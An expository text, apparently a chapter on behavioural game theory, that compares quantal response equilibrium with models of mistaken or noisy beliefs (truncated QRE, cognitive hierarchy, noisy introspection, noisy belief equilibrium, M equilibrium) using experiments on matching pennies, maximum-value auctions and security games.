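Row expects column to play Left often and takes advantage by playing Up almost every time. Column expects row to be careless and doesn't guard against Up as much as it should. Both players have a precision of 3. An analyst who assumes their beliefs are correct and estimates precision from the observed frequencies will get about 3.6 for row and 0.7 for column, and so will mistake column's wrong belief for carelessness.

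### Truncated QRE and steps of reasoning

Rogers and colleagues developed a more general model, subjective QRE. Players know how someone with any given precision would behave, but they may disagree about how common each precision is. In truncated QRE, a special case, each player believes that no one else's precision exceeds a certain limit, but knows the relative frequencies of precisions below it. The limit rises with a player's own precision, so more precise players have more accurate beliefs. Rogers and colleagues justify this partly by evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

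Truncated QRE is closely related to the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, in which players reason a limited number of steps. Suppose the possible precisions are 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, one for each step, and each player believes that everyone else is at a lower step. Players at step 0 choose at random, those at step 1 respond to random play, and those at step 2 respond to a mixture of steps 0 and 1. Each step depends only on the ones below it, so we can solve the model from the bottom up without looking for a fixed point. As γ grows, everyone above step 0 comes close to best responding. Rogers and colleagues prove that in almost all games, average behaviour then approaches that of the cognitive hierarchy model if the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution in both models.

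With an average of 1.5 steps, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts 89% Up and 28% Left in the running example. Every row player above step 0 plays Up, because they all expect column to play Left at least 20% of the time. The prediction for column is reasonable, but Ochs's row players chose Up only 53% to 61% of the time in the three main blocks. Wrong beliefs without noisy responses therefore don't explain these data.

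Rogers and colleagues ran 17 matrix games, which each subject played once. The models fitted about equally well in most games, but two show where they differ. In the first, players choose A, B or C, and they can reason towards the Nash action, C, only if they start by expecting it to be played. Subjects chose C 63% of the time. QRE predicted 64%, while the best-fitting cognitive hierarchy model predicted that everyone would choose at random.

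The other was a matching pennies game that listed Down twice and Right twice.

| | Left | Right (listed twice) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 50, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Down (listed twice)** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Row players chose Up 78% of the time, so Right was worth 17.8 to column players and Left only 12.2, yet column players chose Left 71% of the time. This violates payoff monotonicity if column players knew how often row players chose Up. But if they expected row players to pick one of the three listed rows at random, they expected Down two-thirds of the time, which made Left the better action. The fitted QRE predicted 33% Left and the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 50%. Both predictions were too low, but the cognitive hierarchy model's was closer.

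### Noisy introspection

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt proposed noisy introspection in 2004 for games that people play only once. A player responds noisily to a belief about the opponent. That belief is a noisier response to a belief about what the opponent expects, and so on, with noise increasing at every step until play at the far end of the chain is random. This chain replaces the fixed point of quantal response equilibrium, so beliefs need not match behaviour.

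Suppose precision in the running example starts at 3 and halves with each step. Row then expects column to play Left 32% of the time, and row plays Up 86% of the time. Column expects row to play Up 87% of the time, which is almost exactly right, and plays Left only 10% of the time. Given how column actually plays, Down is the better action for row. An analyst who assumed that the players' beliefs were correct would conclude that row usually makes the wrong choice, although row responds sensibly to a mistaken belief.

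Liu and Maccheroni point out that this model makes sense only if the noise comes from limited reasoning. If the random terms were tastes with a known distribution, there would be no reason for them to grow as a player thinks further ahead.

### Noise in beliefs instead of choices

Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium reverses the assumptions of QRE. Players always choose a best response, but to a belief drawn at random from a distribution that depends on how the opponent actually plays. The two main conditions on this distribution are that the median belief is correct and that beliefs about an action shift upwards when the opponent plays it more often. The equilibrium is still a fixed point, but it links choice probabilities to distributions of beliefs.

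In the running example, suppose column plays Left more than 20% of the time. More than half of row's beliefs about Left are then above 20%, so row plays Up more than half the time. More than half of column's beliefs about Up are then above 50%, so column plays Left less than half the time. These limits give the same 15% rectangle that regular QRE allows, so we can't tell from choice frequencies in this game alone whether the noise is in beliefs or in choices.

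Other games can distinguish noisy belief equilibrium from QRE. The predictions of noisy belief equilibrium stay the same when we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number or add a constant to them, and no regular QRE model has both properties. But noisy belief equilibrium predicts that players never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) reports that players chose such actions 2% to 4% of the time in the first stage of an experiment.

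### Asking players what they believe

Friedman and Ward's experiment tested the assumptions about beliefs and choices separately. It had 164 subjects, mainly students. The main games were six versions of matching pennies in which only row's prize for Up-Left changed. One version was the running example with every payoff multiplied by 20. Subjects first played 20 rounds. In each of 40 more rounds, 110 of them stated the probability that a player in the other role had chosen a given action in the first 20, and then chose an action themselves. Subjects received no feedback until the end, so they couldn't learn from results.

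To encourage honest answers, the experimenters used a list of choices between $5 if the event had occurred and $5 with a probability of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. A subject's stated belief determined every choice on the list, and the computer paid out one choice selected at random. Subjects did best by stating their true beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

Beliefs were noisy. Each subject stated a belief five times for the same game, and the highest and lowest answers differed by an average of 24 percentage points for row players and 21 for column players. Beliefs generally moved in the right direction when opponents' behaviour changed, and people chose an action more often when they believed it was worth more, but two other assumptions failed.

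Row players violated payoff monotonicity relative to their own stated beliefs. In every game, they chose the worse action more than half the time over a range of beliefs between 5 and 30 percentage points wide. In the version that matches the running example, Up is better when the probability of Left is above 20%, but players who stated beliefs slightly above 20% mostly chose Down. Diminishing value of large payoffs would explain most of these violations, as it might in Ochs's data, although this experiment, like Ochs's, paid in chances of winning a prize.

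Column players' beliefs were also wrong on average. They overwhelmingly expected row to choose Up when the prize for Up-Left was large, but in the running example row players chose Up only 50% of the time in the first stage. Row players' beliefs about column were much closer to the truth. If row plays Up half the time, logit QRE, which assumes correct beliefs, predicts that column will play Left 50% of the time at any precision. Column players actually chose Left 27% of the time, which makes sense if they expected row to choose Up much more often than it did.

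Friedman and Ward suggest that being in the row role made people think harder about their opponents. They checked this with games in which one player has an action that is always better. On average, row players estimated a 56% chance that their opponent would anticipate that action and respond to it, while column players estimated 33%. The true figure was about 78%. The experimenters assigned roles at random, so the roles probably caused the difference.

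Asking about beliefs also changed how people played. In the running example, the frequency of Up fell from 50% in the first stage to 38% in the second. In a game with a smaller prize for Up-Left, it rose from 40% to 61%. So we can't assume that people who state their beliefs play like those who don't.

### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis replace the requirement that beliefs be correct with a weaker one. In an M equilibrium, players choose actions more often when they believe those actions are worth more, and their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' true choice frequencies would. A player may be wrong about those frequencies as long as the error doesn't change the ranking. In the running example, the row player can assign Left any probability above 20%, and the column player can assign Up any probability above 50%. The choice frequencies must still lie in the 15%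 rectangle.

The test used five matching pennies games. Each game added different constants to the payoffs, but a player's gain from switching actions stayed the same. Nash equilibrium, logit QRE and models of limited reasoning therefore predict the same play in all five. Subjects played each game for eight rounds, with a new opponent every time, and reported their beliefs in each round.

Choices and beliefs both differed significantly between games, and average beliefs differed from average choices in every game. Both averages were nevertheless inside the M equilibrium sets. Subjects chose the best response to their own stated belief 65% of the time. Logit QRE assumes that beliefs are correct and that only payoff differences matter, and both assumptions failed here. Changing only the assumption about beliefs would not fix the model, because a logit player whose beliefs stay the same doesn't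 react to the added constants.

*S Equilibrium* includes a symmetric game that isolates the assumption of correct beliefs. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y | Choices | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

Suppose both players choose B most often. Y is then worth more than R, so payoff monotonicity requires them to choose Y more often than R. But when Y is more common than R, Y is also worth more than B, so they should choose Y more often than B, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, B cannot be the most common choice in any regular QRE of this symmetric game. On average, the subjects believed that R was slightly more common than Y. Given that belief, B is the best action, but only by about 0.4 points. The average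 belief explains why B was the most common choice but does little to explain why 88% chose it.

### Separating noise from beliefs in an auction

Researchers can also study beliefs without asking people to report them. In a maximum-value auction, two bidders each see a private signal, a whole number from 0 to 10. The object is worth the higher of the two signals to both bidders. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each bids their own signal.

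Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle found in 2010 that people bid far more than this. To test whether mistaken beliefs about others were responsible, the researchers added a second phase in which each subject bid against a computer that copied the subject's own earlier bids. Bids changed little, although subjects should now have known how their opponent behaved. The researchers took this as evidence against explanations based on mistaken beliefs.

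In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) repeated the experiment with 46 students and reached a different conclusion. They first note that overbidding costs little. Against an opponent who bids their signal, a bidder with a signal of 8 loses nothing by bidding 12, because a winning bidder pays only the opponent's signal, which never exceeds the object's value. But bidding 4 reduces expected profit by about 0.73. Payoff-sensitive errors therefore lead to more overbidding than underbidding.

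Errors by others also make overbidding worthwhile for bidders with low signals. If the opponent bids at random, winning reveals nothing about the opponent's signal. The object is then worth 5 on average to a bidder with a signal of 0, and 5 is the best bid. The subjects' median bids followed this pattern. They were between about 3 and 5 for low signals and slightly above the signal for high ones.

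The same reasoning explains why the second phase doesn't cleanly separate noise from beliefs. Subjects who bid their signal in the first phase now face a computer that does the same, so any higher bid would do as well as bidding their signal again. Those who bid wildly are probably imprecise and will respond little to the new opponent.

Camerer and colleagues therefore fitted models with different beliefs to the first-phase bids. In one, bidders partly ignore the connection between an opponent's bid and signal, and in another they reason a limited number of steps. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

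| Beliefs | One precision for everyone | A precision for each bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1,447.8 | −1,317.6 |
| Partly ignoring the connection | −1,440.4 | −1,289.7 |
| Limited steps of reasoning | −1,346.3 | −1,280.9 |

If everyone has the same precision, allowing for limited reasoning improves the fit by about 101 points with one extra parameter. Keeping beliefs correct but letting precision differ between people improves it by 130 points with 45 extra parameters. Once precision can differ, adding limited reasoning improves the fit by only another 37 points. Much of what looks like differences in belief could therefore be differences in precision, or the reverse. Using only first-phase estimates, the models with correct beliefs also predicted roughly the right pattern of bids in the second phase, but their predictions were too high for large signals.

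### Why researchers still assume correct beliefs

The main argument for assuming correct beliefs is that this restricts what a model can explain. Friedman and Ward show what happens in the running example if both choices and beliefs are noisy. If column plays Left more than 20% of the time, more than half of row's beliefs still favour Up. But given each of those beliefs, row now plays Up more than half the time, not always, so row is only guaranteed to play Up more than a quarter of the time overall. The set of possible outcomes grows from 15% of the square to 51%, so choices alone provide a much weaker test.

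A model that can assign players any beliefs can lose the restrictions on their behavior. *S Equilibrium* describes a game in which both players get 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. Regular QRE requires each player to choose A between 1/2 and 2/3 of the time in a symmetric equilibrium. A player who expects the other to choose at random chooses A, and one who expects the other to choose A chooses B. A model that allows any mixture of these two types can therefore produce any frequency of A from 0% to 100%.

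Assuming that beliefs are correct also leaves fewer parameters to estimate. Without that assumption, a researcher must estimate the precision a player attributes to others as well as the player's own, and decide whether each will be the same in the next game. The assumption is more plausible when people have had time to learn. Friedman and Ward gave their subjects no feedback, and Goeree and Louis allowed eight rounds of each matching pennies game, so neither experiment shows what people believe after long experience.

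### Planning against an estimated λ

A mistaken belief about errors can do more harm when someone uses it to make a plan. In a security game, a defender divides guards between several targets, and an attacker observes how often each target is guarded before choosing which target to attack. If the attacker follows the logit rule, the defender can estimate λ from past attacks and choose the best allocation against an attacker with that λ. Rong Yang and colleagues proposed this method in 2011. Only the attacker makes errors, so there is no fixed point to solve, but the defender's plan still depends on the estimate of λ.

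For example, suppose one guard must cover a port and a power station. If an attack on the port succeeds, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 4. If an attack on the power station succeeds, the attacker gains only 1 but the defender loses 10. If the guard is at the site attacked, both get 0. The table shows the defender's average loss.

| Time the guard spends at the port | Attacker's λ = 1 | Attacker's λ = 4 | Perfect attacker |
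|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (best against a perfect attacker) | 4.40 | 4.40 | 0.80 |
| 64% (best if λ = 4) | 2.98 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| 47% (best if λ = 1) | 2.54 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 42% (limits the harm from errors) | 2.56 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 29% (same loss at either target) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

At 80%, the attacker is indifferent between the targets. The defender hopes the attacker will choose the port, but a logit attacker chooses the power station half the time. A defender who estimates λ at 4 when it is 1 expects to lose 1.63 but loses 2.98.

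The 42% allocation uses a rule from a method that James Pita and colleagues published in 2012. When the attacker chooses a target that isn't the best one for the attacker, the rule limits the extra harm to the defender to a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up, and here that multiple is one. The rule doesn't require an estimate of λ, but the defender still has to choose the multiple.

Pita and colleagues' method did at least as well as the quantal response method in over 90% of 104 security games against human attackers. This doesn't show that a wrong λ was the problem, because their method also protects against other mistakes in the model of the attacker.

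A 2013 follow-up by Thanh Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the assumed payoffs were at least partly responsible. They kept the logit rule but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, with weights estimated from data. In experiments with 547 people, a defender who planned against this model did significantly better than one who used Pita and colleagues' method.
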